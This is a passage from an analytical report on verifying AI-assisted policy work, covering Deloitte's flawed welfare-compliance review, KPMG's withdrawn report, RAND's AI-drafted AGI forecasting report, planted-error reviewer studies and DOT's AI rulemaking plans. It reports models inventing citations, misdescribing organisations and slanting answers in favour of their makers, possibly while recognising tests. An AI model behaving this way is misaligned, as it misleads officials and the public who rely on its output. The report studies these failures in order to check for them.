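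Deloitte blamed this last step for the false references. If that is right, the model introduced errors into citations for evidence that people had already gathered and used. But the model may have supplied some sources itself, or at least their web addresses. Two addresses in the original footnotes end in a repeated site name with a plus sign and a number, which looks like text copied from ChatGPT after a web search.

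Deloitte also gave differing accounts of its own checking. In the September letter, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output, corrected some errors and missed others. In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR could not easily have made up for this lapse, because it did not know that Deloitte was using AI on citations and had not agreed to it.

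### Did the findings survive the corrections?

On 22 August Deloitte wrongly told DEWR that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. In a letter of 26 September, which appears in a second set of files from DEWR (2025), Deloitte acknowledged that it had also corrected the *Amato* summary in the body of the review. It still maintained that none of the changes affected the findings or recommendations. DEWR publicly agreed that the substance was intact, although one of its deputy secretaries, Tania Rishniw, had warned Deloitte earlier that month that the errors risked undermining it.

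Rudge objected that the recommendations could not be trusted because an AI had done the core analysis, by which he meant the work on the code. He also objected that Deloitte had replaced single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular piece of evidence.

The first objection is the weaker one. DEWR had approved the use of AI on the code, although the July version didn't disclose this. Mistakes in footnotes are also poor evidence about code analysis, which is a different task. But they give some reason to doubt Deloitte's review process, which was supposed to cover both. Software engineers could test the analysis by tracing a random sample of rules by hand from the legislation to the code.

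The second objection has better support, partly from Deloitte's own list of corrections. The July report cited Burton Crawford's nonexistent book six times with specific page ranges, such as 47–9 and 122–5. Deloitte replaced all six citations with one real chapter she co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. Someone who had drawn six claims from that chapter should have been able to give a page number for each.

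Another replacement looks just as improvised. The July report cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with a real article of hers on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office, introduced with "Cf", which lawyers use for a source worth comparing rather than one that directly supports the claim. It also added an article by other authors on regulation in general.

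The correction to one of Carney's articles fits Deloitte's account much better. The false reference has the same author, journal, year and issue as the real one, and only the title and page range are wrong. A model asked to complete a partial citation could easily have made that mistake. So Deloitte's first explanation, that a few titles "did not fully match" their sources, is plausible for Carney but hard to believe for Burton Crawford and Adams.

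Deloitte's statement that the findings did not change doesn't answer Rudge's criticism. Findings could stay the same after losing some academic references either because they rest on interviews and computer code or because they never rested on any evidence. Somebody has to check what each finding depends on to know which is the case.

### How a support check works

For each citation, the checker does the following.

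1. Isolate the claim. One sentence often makes two or three, and the source may support only one of them.
2. Find the passage in the source that is supposed to support it.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is about something else.
4. Ask whether the conclusion needs the claim. If it does, look for other evidence.

In one disputed recommendation, Deloitte cited Carney's article when advising DEWR to draw up an overall strategy for developing the system, including a modular design, meaning one built from parts that can be changed separately. The journalist who questioned DEWR pointed out that Carney actually argues against excessive conditionality. Conditionality is the practice of making benefits depend on requirements such as attending appointments.

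Deloitte replied that there was no real conflict. In its reading, Carney objects to rigid systems that treat everyone alike, while a modular design would leave more room for human judgment in complicated cases. This is reasonable, since somebody can oppose harsh benefit conditions and still favour modular software. But the reply shows only that the article doesn't contradict the recommendation. The argument for modularity is Deloitte's own, so the result at step three is partial support at best. The weak support matters little at step four, because the case for modular software doesn't depend on a welfare scholar's support.

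Janina Boughey, a law academic who co-wrote some of the substituted works, checked them against the review's claims. She told the Australian Financial Review that they did not support one citation and might support two others, "though not in any particularised way". Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that Deloitte had simply cited the wrong publications. In October, Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the corrected version contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned the relevance of their own work to it. All the substituted works are real, so a check that only confirmed that sources exist would have passed them.

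### Which conclusions needed the false sources

Many of the review's main findings describe DEWR's own system, including poor documentation and undetected defects, and deleting a nonexistent book about welfare law does not weaken them. Footnotes in both documents cite interview records and internal files, and Deloitte also had the code. There is also outside evidence that the system was faulty. According to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had found that cancellations of income support under the same scheme were unlawful. The subtitle of the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the problem as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

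Claims about what good regulation looks like are less well supported. The Statement of Assurance, published as DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists a review of academic literature among its sources of evidence. Its first example of that literature is the nonexistent book attributed to Burton Crawford. Rudge told the Associated Press that Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without reading it. Where the literature was a claim's main support, readers have little more than Deloitte's word for it.

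Errors in the legal claims matter most, because Deloitte was testing whether code complied with the law. Besides the invented quotation, Deloitte cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security legislation, which DEWR staff found do not exist. Even if the quotation describes the law fairly, no judge said it in that case. A lawyer would have to check each legal standard that Deloitte applied against the legislation. If the standards are right, the findings on compliance can stand without the quotation.

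These findings still mattered more than a year later. In October 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that DEWR was about to resume some of the most severe automated penalties, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier. Advocates for welfare recipients objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

Deloitte and DEWR hold documents that could largely settle the dispute. The most useful are the source list and draft citations that the team gave the model. If the drafts already cited the real chapter beside the six claims, the model corrupted good references and Deloitte is right. If they contained gaps, or names with no work cited, Rudge is right about those claims. Deloitte also sent DEWR a marked-up copy of the changes, labelled "Not for distribution", which would show whether the claims stayed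 the same while the sources cited for them changed.

### What a support check costs

The main report has 141 footnotes. At five minutes each, checking that the sources exist takes less than 12 hours, and the checker can skip sources she has already looked up. She can't skip repeated sources when checking whether they support the report's claims. For example, seven footnotes cite one publication by the Australian National Audit Office, always with page numbers between 4 and 9. One lookup shows that the publication exists, but to check support she has to compare it with the claim at each of the seven footnotes.

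Many of the sources are books, statutes and legal articles, so suppose each footnote takes 15 minutes. The support check then takes about 35 hours, three times as long as the existence check. At 50 US dollars an hour, it costs about 1,760 dollars. A specialist at three times that rate would cost about 5,300 dollars, still less than 2% of Deloitte's fee. The specialist may be worth the money, since a junior researcher can find page 33 of Carney's article but may not see how an argument about conditionality relates to software design.

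An office with less time can start at the fourth step. It lists the recommendations it intends to act on, identifies the claims each one depends on, and checks only those claims. Any errors elsewhere in the document will remain, but they are less likely to affect a decision.

Software can shorten the second step, finding the passage. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. It links each factual statement to a page, highlights the relevant text, and declines to answer when the library doesn't contain enough evidence. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, and sustained use was associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week.

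Those figures measure time, not how often the cited pages supported the answers. A page-level link doesn't guarantee that support. Karnatak and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and others, who found that many citations in AI-written answers only partially supported the text. The reader still has to make the judgment at step three, but she can make it sooner.

An office could ask a second model to make that judgment. The share of unsupported claims the model catches is a more informative measure of its accuracy than how often it agrees with a human reader. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are unsupported. A checker that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reader 90% of the time but catches none of the ten. Another checker catches eight of them and wrongly flags 15 sound claims. It agrees with the human only 83% of the time, but it leaves two errors instead of ten, and a person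 has to reread only 23 claims. Measuring the share caught still depends on human verdicts, and Boughey's "might" shows that even an expert judging her own work can't always give a clear verdict.

### Facts that no reference lookup would catch

Some false claims are about real organisations rather than publications. In October 2025 the consultancy KPMG published a report on how organisations were using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It withdrew the report in June 2026. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) states that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report described their AI use incorrectly. The AI-detection company GPTZero attributed the errors to hallucination.

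Looking up the four names would not have revealed a problem, because all four organisations exist. Checking each description against its source would help if the report cited one, but a source can also be out of date or mistaken. The most direct check is to send each organisation the sentences about it and ask whether they are true. The email takes a few minutes to write and the reply may take a week or two, whereas KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months.

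This check can mislead, because an organisation may deny a claim that is true but embarrassing. DEWR, for instance, would have had reasons to dispute a finding that its penalties were unlawful. When an organisation objects to a claim, the checker should ask for documents that show what is wrong with it and compare them with the evidence behind the claim.

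## RAND's AI-drafted report on forecasting AGI: checking a whole manuscript

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation in the United States, had language models write most of a report. Unlike Deloitte's team, which used AI on its citations without telling its client, the researchers disclosed this at the front and described how they checked the text. The report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reviews the methods people use to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It mainly uses "AGI" to mean AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It also advises the American government on how to prepare, so its omissions matter as well as the soundness of its references.

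### From outline to finished report

The four authors worked with AI models from October to December 2025. The lead researcher wrote structured outlines and set the direction of the argument. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5, turned the outlines into drafts using what they had learned in training. The team checked the drafts against original sources and added recent publications.

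The team then revised the draft through dozens of exchanges with the models. A reviewer would point out a citation error, an unclear argument or missing context, a model would propose a change, and the reviewer would accept it or ask for another. Even near the end, the team used the models for small improvements and help with fact-checking.

The manuscript also went through RAND's usual quality assurance, and its acknowledgments list 20 people who gave feedback on it. They include Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the forecasting models the report reviews, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society more slowly than many forecasters do. Finally, each of the four authors independently checked every reference, partly with an AI model's help and partly without.

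That last step takes a lot of time. The first chapter lists 34 references. If the whole report has 150 and four people each spent five minutes on every one, they would need 50 hours in total just to confirm that the sources exist. Checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, as Deloitte's review needed, might take 15 minutes per reference, or 150 hours in total.

### What the authors found but did not count

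The same faults recurred in the drafts. The models gave wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, cited the wrong version of a paper and sometimes cited papers that don't exist. Some information was out of date, some passages conflated distinct concepts, and some stated a claim more confidently than its source did. The drafts also repeated points across sections, used terms inconsistently and made claims without adequate support. Checking that each cited paper existed would have caught only some of the citation errors. Somebody had to read the sources and the whole manuscript to find the other faults.

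Sarma and colleagues are confident that any remaining errors don't materially affect their conclusions. They don't report how many errors they found, so a reader can't tell whether the models got one reference in five wrong or one in a hundred, or estimate how many errors are left.

The final check could have provided such an estimate, because four people went through the same references independently. Ecologists estimate animal populations with a method called capture-recapture, which also works for errors. Suppose one author finds 12 errors and another finds ten, with eight in common. The second author has found two thirds of the first author's errors, so her ten are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is left. This estimate is better than none, though it is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

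The authors also write that working with AI let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous synthesis more quickly. This may well be true, but they don't report how many hours drafting or checking took, or compare the report with a similar one that people wrote unaided. The dates don't show whether AI made the work faster either. Drafting took about three months, and peer review was still under way in February 2026.

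Other researchers have found that checking uses up some of the time AI saves. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% used more than a quarter of that time to check its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira think they would need months to fully review the research their own AI agents produced within weeks. RAND could test its claim by having the next team record its hours, listing drafting and checking separately, and comparing the total with that for a conventional report of similar length.

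### What reviewers catch when somebody knows the errors

Researchers have planted errors in papers to measure what share reviewers catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler.

He then gave the papers to several leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven errors were all omissions. Litvak had deleted, for example, one paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with its disclosures about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan in advance). Those omissions would lead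 a careful reviewer to ask whether the authors had reported only the results that suited them.

Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. He did not check all 100 errors by hand, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers. But a separate study, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), got similar results in eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system it tested caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

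Litvak did not measure false alarms, meaning comments that object to something that isn't wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and roughly seven of those 51 identified planted errors. Some of the others were probably right, because the papers had flaws of their own, but a person would have to read them all to find out which.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking GPT-5.5's comments on one paper would take about eight hours. If the checker's time costs 50 dollars an hour, checking the 30-cent review would cost about 400 dollars. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments in all, about 364 a paper before removing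 duplicates, so finding the extra 22 errors by pooling their comments would be expensive.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had AI systems review clean copies. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%. But that rate counts only clear-cut objections, and much of what a reviewer says about a policy report is open to interpretation. Nguyen's team offered its reviewing tool to the public. Users voted down 283 of its comments, and an AI judge classed 109 of those as false alarms.

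Human reviewers miss more errors than one might expect from these figures. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major planted errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of them in the three papers, or about a third at best. Short training courses made little difference. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier experiment in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

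These numbers come from different papers and different errors, so they don't prove that AI reviewers are better. Kim's team made a fairer comparison because its AI and human reviewers assessed the same manuscripts. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

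So RAND was right to have people and models check the manuscript repeatedly, because one reading by either would probably have missed many errors. But the planted-error studies mostly measure how well reviewers find mistakes in what a paper says. Only Litvak's deletions tested whether reviewers notice missing material, and the AI systems found those errors the hardest to catch.

### What a policy report leaves out

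People also struggle to notice omissions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study in which reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials. These reviewers had an advantage because medical researchers have agreed on what a trial report should contain. Anyone with the standard checklist can check whether a report explains how patients were assigned to treatments.

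No such checklist covers a policy synthesis, a report that combines existing evidence to advise on a decision. Whoever writes one decides which evidence to describe and which options to compare, and an official then usually chooses among those options. If the report leaves out the best option, the official is unlikely to choose it, however accurate the report is.

RAND's summary contains a possible example. It recommends that AI companies track how much of their own research AI is doing, which it describes as the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. It acknowledges that companies may be reluctant to share the figures, and suggests voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements that the government helps to arrange. It doesn't mention a third option, a law requiring companies to report the figures. RAND may have good reasons to prefer a voluntary scheme, but readers of the summary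 can't weigh them.

Leaving out a detail can also mislead. The summary opens with a survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. It cites the survey as a 2025 publication and calls it the most recent large one, but mentions only in a footnote that the answers date from 2023. The source is real and supports the figure, but a reader who skips the footnote could easily mistake two-year-old opinions for current ones. The age of the answers matters because, according to the report, the field moves faster than the publication cycle.

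A third problem is that the report treats its forecasting methods as more independent than they probably are. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They treat the agreement of these "independent methods" as strengthening the signal, while warning that all of them have significant limitations. Elsewhere they write that some of the computing-power models are shaping expectations across research, industry and government. If so, those models have probably influenced the experts who answer surveys and the people who trade on prediction markets. A reviewer can notice this without an outside source, but she has to compare two passages in different parts of the report.

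RAND's team says that its report is not a systematic review. A systematic review publishes its search terms and its rules for including sources, so that another researcher can repeat the search and see what is missing. The team relied on its own knowledge of the field, partly because much of the influential work on AI forecasting appears on blogs and forums rather than in indexed journals. That is reasonable, but it means that checking for omissions requires another expert.

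Drafting from what a model learned in training adds to the risk. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) point out in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that whatever is missing from the training data will be largely missing from the output. They advise policymakers to ask at every stage whom or what the model has under-represented, and to look for that material elsewhere. RAND's team did some of this when it added recent publications. Readers such as Cotra and Narayanan were probably a better safeguard, since people who disagree about a subject tend to notice when their own view has been left out.

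An office without such readers can still do a cheap version of this check.

1. Before anyone opens the draft, a person who knows the field spends an hour listing the options and evidence she expects to find.
2. A model that has not seen the draft makes its own list from the research question alone.
3. A colleague compares both lists with the draft and asks the drafter to explain each absence.
4. Someone sends the options, without the rest of the report, to a few people the policy would affect and asks what is missing.

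This takes perhaps a day, far less than a second full analysis. It also avoids relying on a model to notice what is missing while it reads a polished text, which Litvak's systems did badly. The person's list matters most. In Nguyen's comparison of human and AI reviews, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty.

Keeping the working records would help too. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) falsified half of 50 claims from an AI system's research project and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that were false. A perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the complete record of the project, but 0.268 with only the final report. Rejecting every claim would have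 scored 0.667.

Human reviewers also benefited. In a small trial, four people with the AI auditor and the full record found an average of 3.5 planted errors each within an hour, while four with only the paper and its code averaged 0.25.

RAND's report includes neither its prompts nor its drafts. With the drafts, a reader could see whether the report omits a legal reporting duty because a person cut a model's proposal for one or because nobody raised the idea.

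### What a second model adds

Sarma and colleagues used models from three companies and watched for blind spots that the models might share. A second model adds more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, 9% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% do when they miss the same ones.

Litvak's results fall in between. If his eleven systems had missed errors independently, at the rates he measured, all eleven would have missed about one error in 6,500. Instead, they all missed the same seven out of 100. A twelfth system of the same kind would probably have missed those seven too.

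Other studies have found that models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

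Pooling several models found many more errors in the planted-error studies, but those studies combined the answers differently. Litvak kept every error that any system found, so only one system had to catch it. In a majority vote, a model that catches an error loses to several that make the same mistake. An office should therefore use a second model to collect more objections, and shouldn't treat its agreement as confirmation.

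Choosing a model from a different company may help less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reached a different result, perhaps because the tasks were different.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this directly with 150 errors planted in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheap, weaker model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing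 its own work.

Giving the second model the cited sources may matter as much as who made the model. Zubeldia's team inserted errors into papers by misdescribing the work they cited. In astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited work caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The system had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew that literature. A policy report that cites obscure ministry documents is probably more like the astrophysics papers.

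### Models that assess their makers' rules

Errors can also be biased in one direction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the models that drafted RAND's report, which advises a government on technology that these companies sell. Analysts who ask such models about AI regulation are asking about rules that would bind the companies that made the models.

Finke and Casper (2026) measured one form of this bias in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of prompt. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, and Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable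 ones about the others.

| Company | Estimated partiality |
|---|---:|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | no evidence found |
| Meta | no evidence found |
| Google | no evidence found |

The effects for Anthropic and OpenAI are small, but the researchers think they are large enough to matter in practice. At each of the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. This may be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested. Finke and Casper suggest that researchers working on political topics use models from more than one company, as RAND's team did, or use none at all.

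Using models from several companies guards against favouritism towards any one company, but not against a slant that all the models share. Finke and Casper's method can't detect a shared slant either, because it compares each company's models with other companies' models. For example, a rule on incident reporting would bind every large developer, so all the models could overstate its costs to a similar degree and none would appear biased in the comparison.

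Sarma and colleagues write that no systematic pattern suggested the AI-generated errors had biased their analysis in a particular direction. They knew the drafts well, so their judgment carries some weight. But they don't say how they looked for a pattern, and they give no counts that would let others check. A moderate slant would also be hard to detect in a small number of errors. Suppose 20 errors affected the argument, with 14 making voluntary measures look better and six making them look worse. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 12% of the time.

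Their statement also covers only the errors they noticed, which wouldn't include an option that nobody thought of. Omitting the reporting law would suit the companies whose models wrote the text. But one missing option is very weak evidence of bias, especially since people directed the work and the report also recommends putting the evaluation of AI systems outside the companies' control.

An office could test for a shared slant more directly by giving several models the same reporting rule twice, once for AI developers and once for chemical plants, and asking for the costs, benefits and alternatives. It would repeat this with a few dozen rules, and a specialist who doesn't know the test's purpose would score how favourable each answer is to the rule. Some differences would be legitimate, because software and chemicals pose different risks. But if the models regularly proposed voluntary alternatives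 for AI companies and seldom for chemical companies, the office would know which omission to look for in its next draft.

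## Regulations drafted with AI at the US Department of Transportation: legal review

Unlike a report such as RAND's, which only advises its readers, a regulation binds people who may never have read it, and a mistake in its wording has legal effect until the agency amends it or a court sets it aside. In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) attended a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. According to ProPublica, the news organisation that revealed the plan in January 2026, the presenter took a topic from the audience, entered some keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a rule it intends to make and explains why. One staff member recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text of the rule.

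### What the department planned

The presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations.

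Drafting would take 20 minutes of the plan's 30 days, leaving nearly the whole month for people to check and revise the draft. But the only review that staff heard about in December was their own, and one employee thought the job would be to "proofread this machine product". Fewer people were also available to do it, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys.

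ProPublica relied on department records and six unnamed staff members, and the department did not respond to its request for comment. Official documents support the outline of the story. The Department of Transportation's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, includes plans for "AI-assisted rulemaking" and for using AI to find outdated rules and sort public comments.

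### What has happened since

In August 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) issued an order on its own use of AI. When staff use AI for "a final DOT action document", a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results, which is a stronger requirement than proofreading. However, the order defines neither "validate" nor "final DOT action document". Lawyers don't usually treat a proposed rule as final action, so staff could read the order as not requiring this review for proposed rules, the kind of document Gemini produced in the demonstration. A more general requirement for human oversight may still cover proposed rules.

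The order also has the department delete AI prompts and outputs after seven days, unless somebody has identified them as official records and moved them to another system. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that judges may require an agency to explain how it prompted an AI tool and how staff checked the answers. But a lawsuit over a rule may come a year or more after the drafting, when nobody can reconstruct the deleted prompts to give that explanation.

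By January, the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member. ProPublica did not name the rule, which was still unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the AI's draft with the final text. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that by August the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment.

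Faster drafting may not make rulemaking much faster. The Department of Transportation proposed *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule about how the department makes rules, on 16 May 2025. It received only 18 comments, most of them favourable, but did not publish the final version until 27 April 2026, more than ten months after comments closed. Producing the first draft in 20 minutes would not have shortened that wait.

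An earlier plan to use AI in rulemaking also produced less than its backers expected. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. A later post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted that the White House had not received the large number of rules it was expected to review.

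The review process for a related tool, SweetREX, is a warning because it made objecting more work than agreeing. According to Notice & Comment, managers at the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator treated the tool's recommendations as presumptively correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify themselves in writing. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that reviewers will check too little even without this extra burden.

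### Four layers of legal review

Proofreading is only a small part of what a lawyer has to check. The table divides the work into four layers, with rough guesses at the time needed for a one-page clause. It prices a lawyer's time at 150 dollars an hour.

| Layer | What the lawyer checks | Hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| References and definitions | Whether every cross-reference, date and defined term works | 1 | 150 |
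| Existing law | Whether other statutes or rules duplicate or contradict the clause | 8 | 1,200 |
| Authority | Whether the agency or legislature has the power to make it | 20 | 3,000 |
| Hostile reading | How a court, or a company looking for a way out, would read the words | 30 | 4,500 |
| **Total** | | **59** | **8,850** |

Software can do much of the checking of references and definitions, and a careful clerk can do the rest. People make mistakes here too. The copy of the August order on the department's website gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026" and places the Freedom of Information Act in title 49 of the US Code instead of title 5. The April rule on rulemaking makes the opposite mistake, citing title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations for a section that is in title 49. Nothing suggests that AI wrote either document. The wrong titles are harmless, but the missing date matters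 because offices have six months to report the AI tools they already use, and the order leaves it unclear when the six months began.

The lawyer searches for existing rules that govern the same conduct as the draft regulation. Once she finds a conflict, she can confirm it in minutes, but she can't be sure she has found every conflict.

An agency can make only the rules Congress has authorized. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The agency must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it to publish most proposals, consider comments and give reasons for its decision. A court judges the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Those reasons appear in the preamble, which the presenter reportedly dismissed as mostly "word salad".

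In a hostile reading, the lawyer reads the clause once as a company trying to avoid the duty and once as an official trying to enforce it. For example, the August order requires the department's chief AI officer to approve "high-impact" uses of AI, including those whose output serves as "a principal basis" for binding decisions affecting health and safety. If Gemini writes 85% of a rail safety rule, one lawyer could argue that its draft is a principal basis for the rule, and another that the basis is the judgment of the official who approved it. Both readings are reasonable, and a proofreader would not catch the ambiguity.

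There seems to be no good public figure for how long legislative counsel, the lawyers who draft bills for a legislature, take to review a draft. The time must vary enormously between a one-line amendment and a tax code. For federal regulations, one stage of the process has an official limit. Executive Order 12866 gives the White House office up to 90 days to review a rule, three times DOT's target for producing one, and this limit can be extended.

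Skerry thinks proper checking would cancel out the time saved, because verifying the evidence behind an AI-drafted rule and finding what the AI missed would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. She gives no measurements, and Public Citizen opposes any agency use of AI in rulemaking. She is probably right about missing evidence and other omissions. Her argument is weaker for the wording of a clause, because the lawyer reviewing it has the full text.

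### Testing a 72-hour reporting clause

Suppose an AI system drafts this sentence for a federal bill: "A developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Agency within 72 hours of becoming aware of it." It is short and grammatical, and it resembles real laws. The first layer of review shows that the bill must define "developer", "critical safety incident" and "Agency", but the other problems take longer to find.

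**When the clock starts.** A company can become aware of an incident in stages. For example, software might flag unusual traffic on a Friday evening, and the company might eventually conclude that somebody stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

| Event | Time | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software raises an alert | Friday, 18:00 | Monday, 18:00 |
| An engineer reads the alert | Monday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 |
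| The security team confirms the theft | Wednesday, 15:00 | Saturday, 15:00 |
| The company's lawyer decides that it is a "critical safety incident" | The next Monday, 10:00 | The next Thursday, 10:00 |

On the last reading, the company could report almost 13 days after the alert and still claim to have met a 72-hour deadline. The first reading may become more important as companies automate incident reporting. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI systems will monitor for incidents and file the reports. A court would then have to decide whether a company is aware of an incident that only its software has detected.

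A lawyer can point out the four readings, but choosing among them is a policy decision. Starting the reporting period later gives the agency better reports and fewer false alarms, but it also delays warnings and rewards companies that are slow to investigate.

**Who is covered.** Without a definition, "developer" could include a hospital that adapts a chatbot for its patients. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this by covering developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An AI system asked for a definition might well copy this one. It would work for now, but *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* explains why it could become less suitable over time. Training at that scale cost about 100 million dollars in 2023, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper, so the definition will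 gradually cover smaller companies. Newer ways of building models have also weakened the link between training computation and ability, so a model trained with less computation could be just as dangerous and not be covered.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A company could meet both the state and federal deadlines by reporting to both governments within 72 hours. The definitions of an incident might still conflict, because California counts the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. A federal law that counted every theft would require reports that California doesn't.

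A hurried drafter could also easily miss that California may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The drafted clause looks much stricter because it requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But California also requires companies to alert the authorities within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the clause has no such requirement. California might therefore refuse the substitution, and companies would have to file twice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds another set of rules to compare.

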